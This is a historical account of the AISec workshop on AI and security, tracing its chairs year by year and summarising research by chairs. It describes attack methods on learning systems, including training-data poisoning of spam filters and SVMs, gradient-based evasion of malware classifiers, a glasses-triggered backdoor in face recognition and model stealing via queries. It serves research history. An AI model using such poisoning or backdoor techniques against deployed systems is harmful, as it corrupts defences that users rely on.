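# Who has run the AISec workshop: its chairs and steering committee, 2008 to 2026

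## What AISec is, and who has chaired it each year

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is a one-day research meeting on the overlap between machine learning and computer security. It has run every year since 2008 alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), one of the four conferences that security researchers usually rank highest. ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society behind both events. Some of the research uses machine learning for security work, such as detecting spam or malware. The rest is about how attackers can mislead machine learning systems, corrupt them or extract private data from them.

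### The tie to CCS, and who does what

AISec has no permanent place at CCS, so its organisers have to propose it. Under ACM CCS's *Call for Workshops* (2025), a proposal must contain a draft call for papers, a justification of the workshop's benefit to the CCS community, a format and agenda, the expected number of submissions and attendees, the names of the program chairs and a short biography of each organiser. If the workshop has run before, its organisers must also give the number of submissions, accepted papers and registered attendees for its latest edition. The CCS Organizing Committee reviews every proposal, and its criteria include likely participation and novelty relative to other CCS workshops.

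The organisers of CCS 2010 posted similar terms to the security mailing list Bugtraq. ACM CCS's *Call for Workshops* (2013) has nearly the same list of requirements as today's, although the CCS Steering Committee reviewed proposals then. In return, an accepted workshop gets a day at the conference and its own volume in ACM's digital library. In 2013 CCS also offered to look for money for student travel and invited speakers.

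In 2025, workshop proposals to CCS were due on 14 March, seven months before the workshop, and had to include the chairs' names and a draft of the call. So the chairs have normally drafted the call before CCS approves the workshop, and CCS has a chance to object to it. It is unknown whether CCS has ever asked AISec to change a draft.

The workshop chairs, also called program chairs, run AISec for a given year. They write the call for papers, which sets out the scope, topics and rules, recruit reviewers, and decide which papers to accept. The reviewers make up the program committee, which grew from 20 members in the call from AISec (2012) to 29 in the call from AISec (2017) and about 140 in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026). The steering committee oversees the workshop from one year to the next.

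Some ACM CCS officers have titles that are easily confused with AISec's. The conference's 2026 roster, *Organizing Committee*, lists two "Workshop Chairs", who oversee the CCS workshops as a group and do not run AISec. CCS and AISec also have separate steering committees.

### The chairs, year by year

The closest thing to a full list of chairs is the page *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. It lists the editors of each year's published proceedings from 2008 to 2024, but the volumes for some years credit people who appear to have been officers of CCS rather than chairs of AISec.

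Workshop summaries are better evidence. They are one- to three-page papers in which the year's chairs present AISec in the main CCS proceedings. The 2012 and 2017 calls for papers list the people in charge of the program, and exactly the same names appear on those years' summaries, which is a good reason to trust the summaries in other years. In the table, "carried over" is the number of chairs who had also chaired the year before.

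| Year | Place | Workshop chairs | Carried over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Alexandria, Virginia | Dirk Balfanz, Jessica Staddon | – | Editors only |
| 2009 | Chicago | Dirk Balfanz, Jessica Staddon | 2 | Editors only |
| 2010 | Chicago | Rachel Greenstadt | 0 | Editor only |
| 2011 | Chicago | Alvaro Cárdenas, Rachel Greenstadt, Benjamin Rubinstein | 1 | Uncertain: editors, leaving out one |
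| 2012 | Raleigh | Alvaro Cárdenas, Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein | 2 | Call and summary |
| 2013 | Berlin | Blaine Nelson, Christos Dimitrakakis, Elaine Shi | 1 | Summary |
| 2014 | Scottsdale | Christos Dimitrakakis, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, Benjamin Rubinstein | 1 | Summary |
| 2015 | Denver | Christos Dimitrakakis, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, Arunesh Sinha | 2 | Uncertain: editors, leaving out three |
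| 2016 | Vienna | David Freeman, Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, Arunesh Sinha | 2 | Editors, supported by other years |
| 2017 | Dallas | Battista Biggio, David Freeman, Brad Miller, Arunesh Sinha | 2 | Call and summary |
| 2018 | Toronto | Sadia Afroz, Battista Biggio, Yuval Elovici, David Freeman, Asaf Shabtai | 2 | Editors, supported by other years |
| 2019 | London | Sadia Afroz, Battista Biggio, Nicholas Carlini, Yuval Elovici, Asaf Shabtai | 4 | Summary |
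| 2020 | Online (USA) | Sadia Afroz, Nicholas Carlini, Ambra Demontis | 2 | Summary |
| 2021 | Online (Korea) | Nicholas Carlini, Ambra Demontis, Yizheng Chen | 2 | Editors, supported by other evidence |
| 2022 | Los Angeles | Ambra Demontis, Xinyun Chen, Florian Tramèr | 1 | Summary |
| 2023 | Copenhagen | Maura Pintor, Xinyun Chen, Florian Tramèr | 2 | Summary |
| 2024 | Salt Lake City | Maura Pintor, Xinyun Chen, Matthew Jagielski | 2 | Editors, supported by other years |
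| 2025 | Taipei | Maura Pintor, Matthew Jagielski, Ruoxi Jia | 2 | Summary |
| 2026 | The Hague | Not confirmed | Unknown | – |

The editors and the chairs differ most in 2012 and 2020. The 2012 volume lists Ting Yu, V. N. Venkatakrishnan and Apu Kapadia as editors, while the summary is by Cárdenas, Nelson and Rubinstein (2012), in *Fifth ACM workshop on artificial intelligence and security (AISec 2012)*. The 2012 call lists Yu as "General Chair", above the three program co-chairs, but Yu also edited that year's main CCS proceedings, so the title probably refers to a post at CCS. The call does not mention Venkatakrishnan or Kapadia, even as reviewers. For 2020 the editors are Jay Ligatti and Xinming Ou, and the summary is by Afroz, Carlini and Demontis (2020), in *AISec'20*.

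In four other years, the editors of the AISec volume include all the chairs plus one or two other people. In 2013 the extra editor was Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who did not sign the summary by Nelson, Dimitrakakis and Shi (2013), *Summary/overview for artificial intelligence and security (AISec'13)*. In 2014 it was Gail-Joon Ahn, who did not sign the summary by Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Rubinstein (2014), *Workshop Summary of AISec'14*. In 2017 it was Bhavani Thuraisingham, who is named in neither the call nor the summary by Biggio, Freeman and colleagues (2017), *10th International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2017)*. In 2019 there were two, Lorenzo Cavallaro and Johannes Kinder, who did not sign the summary by Afroz, Biggio and colleagues (2019), *AISec'19*. Ahn and Thuraisingham each edited the main CCS proceedings in the same year as their AISec volume, so they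 were almost certainly not AISec chairs. The evidence is weaker for Sadeghi, Cavallaro and Kinder, because it rests only on their absence from the summaries.

Whoever edited an AISec volume seems to have signed its foreword, so the forewords do not help separate the two groups. Nelson, Dimitrakakis and colleagues signed the 2013 foreword with Sadeghi (*Proceedings of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security*, 2013), and Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and colleagues signed the 2014 foreword with Ahn (*Foreword*, 2014).

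The editors and chairs were the same people in only two of the eight years that have both an editors' list and a summary. These were 2022, when the summary was by Demontis, Chen and Tramèr (2022), in *AISec '22*, and 2023, when it was by Pintor, Tramèr and Chen (2023), in *AISec '23*. The editors' list is therefore weak evidence of who chaired the workshop in the nine other years for which it is more or less the only source.

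Summaries from other years partly make up for this. Every editor of the 2016, 2018 and 2024 volumes also wrote a workshop summary in some other year. So did Carlini and Demontis, two of the three editors for 2021. The third, Yizheng Chen, was a program co-chair that year. The dblp list stops at 2024, but rankdblp, an index of conference papers, has the 2025 summary under Pintor, Jagielski and Jia.

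The 2015 volume has six editors. Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Sinha were probably the workshop's chairs that year, since all three chaired it in a neighbouring year. Indrajit Ray, Xiaofeng Wang and Kui Ren have no other link to AISec's chairs and were probably CCS officers. By the same reasoning, Yan Chen was probably not a chair in 2011. These are guesses based on who chaired in other years, and no workshop summary or call for papers confirms them.

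For 2008 to 2010, the only evidence of who chaired AISec is who edited the proceedings. Staddon and Greenstadt both reviewed for AISec in 2012, so they were connected to the workshop itself and not just to one year's CCS. Balfanz edited two consecutive volumes with Staddon and probably chaired with her too.

### Overlapping terms

By this count, 24 people held 55 chair positions between 2008 and 2025. The whole team changed only once, in 2010, when Greenstadt replaced Balfanz and Staddon. In each of the other 16 handovers, at least one chair stayed, and most often two did. The doubts about 2011 and 2015 do not affect these counts, because none of the four people left out was an editor in an adjacent year.

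Every team from 2015 to 2021 had someone in their first year, someone in their second and someone in their third, because exactly one newcomer in each year from 2013 to 2020 went on to serve three years in a row. In order, they were Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa, Sinha, Freeman, Biggio, Afroz, Carlini and Demontis. Dimitrakakis chaired with Nelson and Shi in 2013, with Mitrokotsa and Rubinstein in 2014, and with Mitrokotsa and Sinha in 2015. When Dimitrakakis left, Mitrokotsa had two years' experience and Sinha had one, and Freeman joined them for 2016. Mitrokotsa left the next year, and Biggio and Miller arrived.

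The sequence broke in 2022, when Yizheng Chen did not return after one year and Demontis served with two new chairs, Xinyun Chen and Tramèr. It had resumed by 2024, with Xinyun Chen in a third year as chair, Pintor in a second and Jagielski in a first.

Nobody is known to have chaired more than three times. Rubinstein is the only one to have come back after a gap, in 2014. The pattern is regular enough to suggest a custom, perhaps even a rule, but this is inferred from names and dates. If the custom held in 2026, Pintor stepped down and Jagielski and Jia stayed on. That fits the 2026 program committee, which includes Pintor but not the other two. The committee list is weak evidence, though, because AISec's *17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2024) lists both Pintor and Jagielski as reviewers in a year when they were almost certainly chairs.

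This overlap makes the yearly handover much easier. CCS asks for last year's submission and attendance figures with each proposal, and a returning chair will usually have them. Chairs also reuse text. In their introduction to the 2012 workshop, Cárdenas and colleagues called AISec "the premier venue for this particular fusion of application, algorithms, and theory". Nelson and colleagues used the same sentence a year later, and Nelson was the only person on both teams.

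Continuity probably mattered more in the early years, when AISec relied on its chairs even for a website. The 2012 site was on the servers of Microsoft Research, where Rubinstein worked. The 2014 page, *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security*, was on the website of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, where Mitrokotsa worked. By 2017 the workshop had its own site.

Chairs also often serve as reviewers before and after their terms. The 2012 program committee included Staddon and Greenstadt, who had probably already chaired, and Dimitrakakis, Shi and Mitrokotsa, who were about to. The 2017 committee included Cárdenas, Mitrokotsa, Nelson and Rubinstein, and also Carlini, who became a chair in 2019.

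It is harder to credit a change in the call for papers to any one person because a new chair nearly always joined people who had worked on the previous call. It should be easiest for 2010, 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2022, when at most one chair returned from the previous year.

### The steering committee

Much less is known about the steering committee. The calls for 2012 and 2017 list organisers and reviewers but no steering committee. AISec's websites for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all have a heading for one, so it existed by 2024 and may be much older.

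The steering committee's membership is unconfirmed for every year. It is therefore unclear whether Nelson, Biggio, or J. D. Tygar of the University of California, Berkeley, who all have long ties to the workshop, have served on it. Tygar was on the program committee in 2012 and 2017. Nelson chaired the workshop in 2012 and 2013 and was a reviewer in 2017, and Biggio chaired it from 2017 to 2019. Any of them would be a natural choice for the steering committee, but these roles don't show that they were on it.

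The steering committee's only recorded power is a recent one, helping to choose the workshop's award-winning papers. In 2024 the reviewers chose the best paper from all the submissions, and AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) describes the same procedure. In 2026 the workshop chairs and the steering committee chose together from the eight papers already picked for short "spotlight" talks. They gave two Distinguished Paper Awards, one for AI applied to security and privacy and one for the security and privacy of AI, and named a runner-up for each.

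## 2008 to 2016: the founders, the Berkeley group and the first calls for papers

### The founders and the first programmes

Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon, who edited the first two AISec volumes and probably chaired both workshops, came from security and privacy. Balfanz worked at Google in 2008 and was on the program committee of a workshop on web security, according to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *W2SP 2008* (2008). In a paper at AISec 2009 on finding "hidden" connections on LinkedIn, Staddon argued for a more pragmatic approach to privacy on social networks. ACM's record of that year's volume, *AISec '09* (2009), lists the editors' employers as Google and North Carolina State University. ACM's records often show a person's latest employer, so Staddon may have joined North Carolina State later.

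The organisers wrote in the foreword to the 2009 volume that the new workshop's mission was "to stimulate increased collaboration between the Security and AI communities". The program committee accepted nine of the 20 papers submitted in the first year. Seven were research papers and two were position papers, which argue for a view or direction instead of reporting finished results.

Judging by the titles in dblp's *1st AISecCCS 2008*, three of the nine papers were about usable security, meaning security for ordinary users. Waseem Daher and Ran Canetti wrote about a generalised CAPTCHA (a test that tells people from programs). Patrick Kelley and colleagues wrote about letting users control software that learns their security and privacy policies, and Rachel Greenstadt and Jacob Beal wrote about security for personal devices. Only Kelley's paper came close to access control, the rules on who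 may see or do what. Four other papers applied machine learning or related methods to malware, worms or network attacks.

The share was slightly higher in 2009, at four of the ten papers listed in dblp's *2nd AISec@CCS 2009*. The four included Staddon's paper, George Danezis's method for inferring privacy policies on social networks, and Markus Jakobsson's alternative to CAPTCHAs. In 2010, three of the ten papers in dblp's *3rd AISec 2010* were about setting security policies or deciding who is entitled to what.

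Each of the first two programmes also had one position paper on the security of machine learning itself. The 2008 paper came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, two of whose members later chaired AISec. In the 2009 paper, Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft proposed formally describing a deployed model and the limits on its attacker, then using that description to compute the best possible attack.

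### The Berkeley group's research

The group had been working on the subject since at least 2006, when *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, classified attacks on learning systems and proposed defences. At the first AISec, *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) suggested three directions for research: finding bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learning system; working out how much each capability helps an attacker, since success depends on what the attacker knows and can alter; and developing techniques for learning securely in the presence of an attacker. The paper's eight authors included Blaine Nelson, Benjamin Rubinstein, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar.

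Tygar gave the keynote at AISec 2010, and the group expanded it into an invited paper for the next year's workshop. There Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classified attacks by three properties:

- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, which researchers now usually call poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, for example by sending it inputs that it will misjudge (evasion) or by probing it for information.
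- Security violation: in an integrity attack, harmful inputs pass as harmless. In an availability attack, the model makes so many errors that it becomes useless. In a privacy attack, the attacker learns confidential information from it. The group added privacy after its 2006 paper.
- Specificity: attacks range from targeted ones, aimed at one or a few inputs, to indiscriminate ones, where almost any error will do.

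They also described the contest as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker, who may know *H*, picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for altering the test data. *H* then learns a model *f* from the corrupted training data, and the score depends on how often *f*(*x*) matches the true label *y* on the altered test data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker alters only the test data.

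Their main example was SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of the words in a message to label it as spam, legitimate or unsure. Spammers normally attack such filters by disguising spammy words or adding innocent ones, which is an exploratory integrity attack. The Berkeley group tried a causative availability attack, in which the attacker sends messages containing a huge list of words, such as a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it treats ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to filter out legitimate mail. The victim may then turn off the filter and see the spammer's advertisements.

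In the group's original 2008 study, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages. In a targeted version of the attack, the attacker guesses some of the words in one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, and sends messages containing them so that the filter blocks that email.

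The 2011 paper also covered an integrity attack, this time on a detector of unusual network traffic. The attacker adds junk traffic while the detector is being trained, so that the detector later misses a denial-of-service attack. In one version, the attacker increases the junk by 1% to 15% a week. Faster increases worked within a few weeks, while slower ones took longer but were harder to notice.

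### From authors to chairs

Rubinstein was the first of the group to help run AISec. dblp's *4th AISec@CCS 2011* lists Rubinstein as an editor, along with Greenstadt, Alvaro Cárdenas and Yan Chen, who was probably not a chair. The 2011 workshop had strong Berkeley ties. In the foreword to the *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence*, Rubinstein (2011) introduced a keynote by Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, and the invited paper, which Rubinstein had co-written. Huang and colleagues thanked that year's organisers, who included Rubinstein, for letting them present the paper.

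Nelson joined Rubinstein and Cárdenas as a chair in 2012, which gave the Berkeley group two of the three places. Nelson and Rubinstein had both left Berkeley by then. Nelson had finished a doctorate there with the dissertation *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). Joseph chaired the dissertation committee, and Tygar was a member. Nelson was at the University of Tübingen in 2011 and at Potsdam by 2013. Rubinstein was at Microsoft Research in 2011 and had moved to the University of Melbourne by 2014.

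Tygar was an author in 2008, 2011 and 2013, the keynote speaker in 2010 and a reviewer in 2012 and 2017. There is no record of Tygar chairing the workshop or editing its proceedings. If Tygar influenced the workshop's leadership, it was probably through former students and co-authors.

The other chairs of these years brought a wider range of research:

- Greenstadt, the only editor in 2010, worked on helping people with security decisions. In a 2009 AISec paper, Greenstadt, Sadia Afroz and Michael Brennan proposed software agents that would share such decisions with their users, since people and machines both find them hard.
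- Cárdenas worked mainly on the security of industrial control systems, and also wrote about big data in security.
- Elaine Shi, a chair in 2013, worked on cryptography and privacy at the University of Maryland.
- Christos Dimitrakakis worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, and on decisions under uncertainty.
- Aikaterini Mitrokotsa came from network security, and like Dimitrakakis was at Chalmers in 2014.
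- Arunesh Sinha worked on game-theoretic models of security. At AISec 2013, Sinha and two co-authors presented a method for predicting with whom Facebook users would want to share a post.
- David Freeman fought spam and fake accounts at LinkedIn, and presented a method for detecting "spammy" names in social networks at the same workshop.

Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa already had a connection to the Berkeley group. They helped edit a volume from a 2010 workshop on privacy and security in data mining, which included *Classifier Evasion* by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2011). Both later joined members of the group as AISec chairs. The chairs probably recruited people they knew, but no source describes how they chose their successors.

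New chairs had often already published at the workshop. Nelson, Rubinstein and Greenstadt all had papers at the first AISec. dblp's *6th AISec@CCS 2013* lists papers by six people who later became chairs: Sinha, Freeman, Afroz, Battista Biggio, Brad Miller and Yuval Elovici. Afroz and Miller co-wrote one of those papers with Greenstadt, Joseph and Tygar, on how learning systems can keep up as attackers change their behaviour.

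### When adversarial learning entered the call

The earliest known full call for papers for AISec was posted on 9 May 2011. Its first topic was adversarial learning, as AISec's early calls named adversarial machine learning, followed by robust statistics (methods that tolerate some bad data) and online learning (updating a model as new data arrive). The call appears in *Past Conferences and Journal Special Issues* (2012), a collection of announcements kept by the IEEE Computer Society's committee on security and privacy.

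Kruegel's *Call For Papers* (2009), sent to a mailing list, included a short notice for AISec along with notices for the other CCS workshops. The AISec notice asked for AI approaches to spam and botnets, malware, insider threats, incentives in security and privacy systems, and phishing, but did not mention attacks on learning. CCS used the same wording in *Pre-Conference and Post-Conference Workshops* (2011) and again in ACM SIGSAC's *Post-Conference Workshops (October 19, 2012)* (2012), even though AISec's own call had adversarial learning at the top by then. The full call for 2009 or 2010 could therefore have included attacks on learning too, or the topic could have arrived between 2009 and 2011.

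The order of the 2011 list weakly suggests that the three learning topics at the top were added to an existing list. The other 12 topics, from "Spam detection" onwards, run roughly from the shortest phrase to the longest, and the three learning topics break this pattern.

Rubinstein or Greenstadt could have added the topic, or they could have agreed on it. Rubinstein was a new organiser that year and researched attacks against learning systems. Greenstadt was the sole editor in 2010, when Tygar gave the keynote on adversarial machine learning, and stayed on in 2011.

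Other meetings were also taking up adversarial machine learning. The first GameSec, a conference on game theory and security, listed it in a call for papers posted in March 2010, according to the committee's *Past Conferences and Journal Special Issues* (2011). RAID, a long-running conference on intrusion detection, listed it in a call posted in January 2011, four months before AISec's. So AISec might well have added the topic under different chairs.

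The organisers seem to have promoted attacks on learning as a topic before many people were sending them work on it, though with so few papers it is hard to be sure. In 2011 AISec received 18 submissions and accepted seven research papers and three position papers. Judging by their titles, only one of these was about attacks on learning, a position paper by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov. By 2013 the workshop had a session called "Adversarial learning", with three of that year's ten papers.

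### The calls of 2012, 2014 and 2016

Full topic lists are also available for 2012, 2014 and 2016. The table shows what the chairs added each time. Because the calls for 2013 and 2015 are missing, some additions may date from a year earlier than the table shows.

| Call | Topics | Arrangement | New since the previous call in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 15 | One list | – |
| 2012 | 18 | One list | Computer forensics; big data analytics for security; adaptive side-channel attacks |
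| 2014 | 23 | Three groups | Learning in stochastic games; differential privacy; authorship identification; distributed inference and decision making; secure multiparty computation |
| 2016 | 28 | Three groups and a special topic | Economics of security; high-throughput abuse detection; large-scale active learning; defence against multiple attack vectors; well-resourced adversaries |

The chairs kept adding topics to the call for papers and never dropped one, so all 15 topics from 2011 were still there in 2016. They included CAPTCHAs and access control, which fit the first programmes better than they fit the later chairs' research. The full list is therefore poor evidence of what a given year's chairs cared about, and the topics they added are more useful.

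*AISec 2012*, the call for papers that Zannone (2012) posted to a programming mailing list, opened with big data. The chairs described the growth of big data analytics, systems that collect a company's security alerts in one place, and the use of cloud computing to detect abuse. These topics fit Cárdenas's interest in big data and Rubinstein's job at Microsoft Research, but the match probably means little, because big data was fashionable throughout computing in 2012 and CCS had hosted a workshop on cloud security since 2009.

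The chairs also introduced "systematization of knowledge" papers that year, which were to distil what AI or machine learning had contributed to a series of published security papers. The Berkeley group's 2011 paper was similar, since it organised several years of the group's own work under one classification. But the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had begun inviting such papers in 2010, and AISec's chairs may have copied a popular idea.

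In 2013 Nelson and colleagues described AISec's scope as both the use of AI in adversarial settings and the security and privacy problems that large-scale AI creates. The 2009 notice had covered only the use of AI for security. The chairs opened the 2014 call for papers with a similar balance, noting that electrical grids, road networks and healthcare now depended on AI and that attackers might try to mislead or evade it.

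The chairs also sorted the topics into theory, security applications and "security-related AI problems". One addition to the theory group matched the chairs' earlier work: differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the result of an analysis reveals very little about any one person's data. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa had edited a volume on privacy in data mining, and Rubinstein had co-written the Berkeley group's 2011 paper, which discussed privacy-preserving learning. But differential privacy was already a popular subject by 2014, so other chairs could easily have added it.

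The case for personal influence is stronger for "learning in stochastic games", where each move helps determine, partly by chance, the situation the players face next. The topic is narrow and close to Dimitrakakis's research on reinforcement learning. By 2016, when Dimitrakakis was no longer a chair, the item had become just "learning in games". Of all the changes to the list, this one looks most like an individual's choice of words, although the chairs could have shortened the item in 2015, when Dimitrakakis was still a chair. Secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result without showing each other their data, fits Shi's work in cryptography and may have entered the call in 2013.

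The 2014 chairs also tried presentation-only papers, which could be work published that year or under review elsewhere. These papers got a light review and stayed out of the proceedings, and original submissions had priority. The chairs called this an experiment but gave no reason for it. They may have wanted a fuller programme, since submissions had fallen from 24 in 2012 to 17 in 2013. Submissions were back at 24 in 2014, though it is unclear whether this figure includes presentation-only papers.

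In 2016 the special topic was "Machine learning and security at massive scale". The call from ACM (2016) listed high-throughput systems for detecting abuse, large-scale active learning (where a program chooses which examples people should label) and defences against well-resourced attackers. The chairs also moved big data analytics from the list of applications to the special topic. The topic is very close to Freeman's work at LinkedIn, and 2016 was Freeman's first year as a chair. The chairs themselves pointed to industry, writing that companies such as Google, Amazon and Splunk were increasingly using learning technologies on big data. *Proceedings of the 2016 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security Workshop* (2016) adds Facebook to these examples. Freeman's arrival and the industry trend could both explain the topic, since Freeman was part of that trend.

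"Economics of security" fits Sinha's research, which used game theory to study how defenders should allocate limited resources. The 2009 notice had already included incentives in security and privacy systems as a topic for papers, so the subject was not entirely new.

The 2016 chairs also called the field "secure learning". Barreno and colleagues had used the phrase in their 2008 AISec paper, and it was a keyword of the 2013 workshop summary. None of the 2016 chairs had belonged to the Berkeley group, so they probably took the phrase from earlier calls or from common use in the field. Submissions to the workshop rose from 25 in 2015 to 38 in 2016, and the committee accepted 12.

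### The change of name

Over several years, the workshop changed its name from the "Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence" to the "Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security", which matches the abbreviation it had used from the start. dblp lists the 2010 proceedings under the old name, while ScienceGate lists them as *Proceedings of the 3rd ACM workshop on Artificial intelligence and security*. In 2011 the organisers used the new name in their call and in Rubinstein's foreword, but kept the old one in the title of the proceedings. CCS was still advertising the workshop under the old name in May 2012, and by 2013 the proceedings had the new one.

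The new name came into use around the time adversarial learning appeared in the call for papers, under some of the same organisers. None of them is known to have given a reason for the change. It may have reflected AI becoming the main subject, or they may just have wanted the words in the same order as the abbreviation.

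## 2017 to 2022: Cagliari and the turn to deep learning

### Biggio and the PRA Lab

Battista Biggio chaired AISec from 2017 to 2019. He belongs to the Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRA Lab) at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia. Fabio Roli led the lab for many years. It worked on pattern recognition in general and also on spam filtering and intrusion detection, where people try to fool the classifier. Biggio became known for two papers, one on poisoning and one on evasion, that treated an attack on a learning system as an optimisation problem.

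The first was *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The three researchers looked for the single mislabelled example that would do the most damage if an attacker slipped it into the training data. They fixed the example's false label and searched for the position *p* that maximises

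*L*(*p*) = Σ max(0, 1 − *y* · *f*ₚ(*x*))

Here *f*ₚ is the SVM trained on the clean data plus *p*. The sum runs over a separate set of examples *x* whose true labels *y* are +1 or −1. An example adds nothing if the SVM classifies it correctly by a large enough margin, and it adds more the further it falls on the wrong side, so a high *L* means the classifier is badly damaged.

Because *f*ₚ changes whenever *p* does, trial and error would require retraining the SVM at every step. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov instead derived how the trained SVM shifts when *p* moves slightly. The attacker copies a real example, flips its label, and keeps moving it in the direction that raises *L* fastest. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, one poisoned example added to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

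The second paper was *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), by Biggio, Igino Corona and colleagues. In this attack, the model is already trained and gives each input a score *g*(*x*), which is positive if the model classifies the input as malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious input *x*₀ and looks for the *x* that minimises *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*max. The distance *d* measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and *d*max is the most change allowed.

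A search like this can reach inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score is unreliable. So the paper added a second term that pulls *x* towards regions where legitimate examples are common. In one test, on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing content might break the file. An attacker who cannot see the model can train a substitute on similar data and attack that.

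Both attacks follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change has the most effect. Engineers also train neural networks with gradients, so the approach carried over easily to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

### Links to Berkeley and to AISec before 2017

Nelson, from the Berkeley group, co-wrote both attack papers and was chairing AISec when they came out. Laskov also co-wrote both. At AISec 2009, he had proposed that researchers compute the best possible attack on a given model, and the 2012 paper did this for SVMs. Nelson, Biggio and Laskov had also written a position paper for AISec 2011. Researchers from the Berkeley and Cagliari groups were therefore working together about six years before Biggio became a chair.

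Biggio was also a regular at the workshop by then. For 2013, dblp lists a paper by Biggio, Roli and four co-authors on whether data clustering, which sorts unlabelled examples into groups, is secure against attackers. They studied how an attacker could merge groups by adding a few well-placed examples, or hide examples inside an existing group. In the 2014 call for papers, the organisers thanked Biggio for a modified template that added page numbers to submissions, so he was in touch with them three years before he joined them.

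Biggio had also worked with David Freeman, who chaired from 2016 to 2018. Freeman was the lead author and Biggio a co-author of *Who Are You? A Statistical Approach to Measuring User Authenticity* (2016), a paper on spotting suspicious logins.

### Cagliari's run of chairs

Ambra Demontis, also from Cagliari, was a chair from 2020 to 2022. Demontis had worked on making Android malware detectors harder to evade, and on why an attack built against one model often works on another. For 2020, the workshop summary by Afroz and colleagues and the list of editors point to different chairs. The programme in ACM's *AISEC'20 Proceedings* (2020) supports the summary, because Nicholas Carlini, Demontis and Sadia Afroz led the three sessions and neither editor led one.

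Maura Pintor, a third Cagliari researcher, took over in 2023. Biggio, Demontis and Pintor served three years each in succession, so Cagliari had exactly one chair every year from 2017 to 2025. No other institution has had a similar run. Perhaps each recommended a colleague, or the organisers wanted to keep someone from the lab on the team.

Cagliari's share of the program committee stayed at about 10%, so any growth in the lab's influence in these years came through the chairs. In 2017 AISec listed three Cagliari researchers on a committee of 29: Corona, Roli and Davide Maiorca. The committee list from ACM (2023) has six out of 60, including Biggio and Demontis.

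### The other chairs

The chairs who joined in 2017 and 2018 mostly worked on using machine learning to detect abuse:

- Brad Miller (2017) worked on malware detection at Berkeley and was at Google by 2017. Miller was a co-author of Tygar and Joseph, so the older Berkeley group still had a connection to the chairs.
- Afroz (2018 to 2020) studied how to identify authors, and detect deception, from writing style. Afroz had been writing papers with Rachel Greenstadt, an earlier chair, since at least 2009.
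- Yuval Elovici and Asaf Shabtai (both 2018 and 2019) came from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and worked on detecting malware and network intrusions. Elovici had co-written a paper at AISec 2013 on locating network attacks.

Shabtai and Elovici, both from Ben-Gurion, led sessions close to their own research in 2018, according to ACM's *AISec Proceedings* (2018). Shabtai led the sessions on finding software vulnerabilities and detecting attacks, and Elovici the one on forensics. Biggio led the session on adversarial machine learning.

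From 2019 on, the newcomers mostly worked on attacks against neural networks, or on the private data that such networks can leak:

- Carlini (2019 to 2021) was a doctoral student of David Wagner at Berkeley, outside the group around Tygar and Joseph. Carlini became known for breaking published defences, and for showing that language models memorise parts of their training data.
- Yizheng Chen (2021) moved from one side of the field to the other. Chen co-wrote a paper at AISec 2018 on detecting devices controlled by fraudsters, and was at Baidu that year, according to IEEE's *1st Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2018). By 2021 Chen was working with Wagner on detecting attempts to copy a model by sending it many queries.
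- Xinyun Chen (2022 to 2024) studied at Berkeley under Dawn Song, and co-wrote *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). In that study, a few dozen poisoned images were enough to make a face recognition system misidentify people wearing a particular pair of glasses.
- Florian Tramèr (2022 and 2023) was a doctoral student at Stanford and co-wrote *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which showed how to copy a commercial model by querying it. Tramèr also co-wrote a paper on detecting attacks on deep learning systems for IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020).

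Several of the chairs knew each other from elsewhere. In 2017 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop called Machine Learning and Computer Security. Its call for papers lists a program committee of 13, four of whom later chaired AISec: Afroz, Carlini, Xinyun Chen and Tramèr. A fifth member, Nicolas Papernot, gave the AISec keynote in 2018. Song, who had given the AISec keynote in 2011, was on the steering committee. Carlini and Tramèr also wrote papers together before Tramèr became an AISec chair in 2022, the year after Carlini left.

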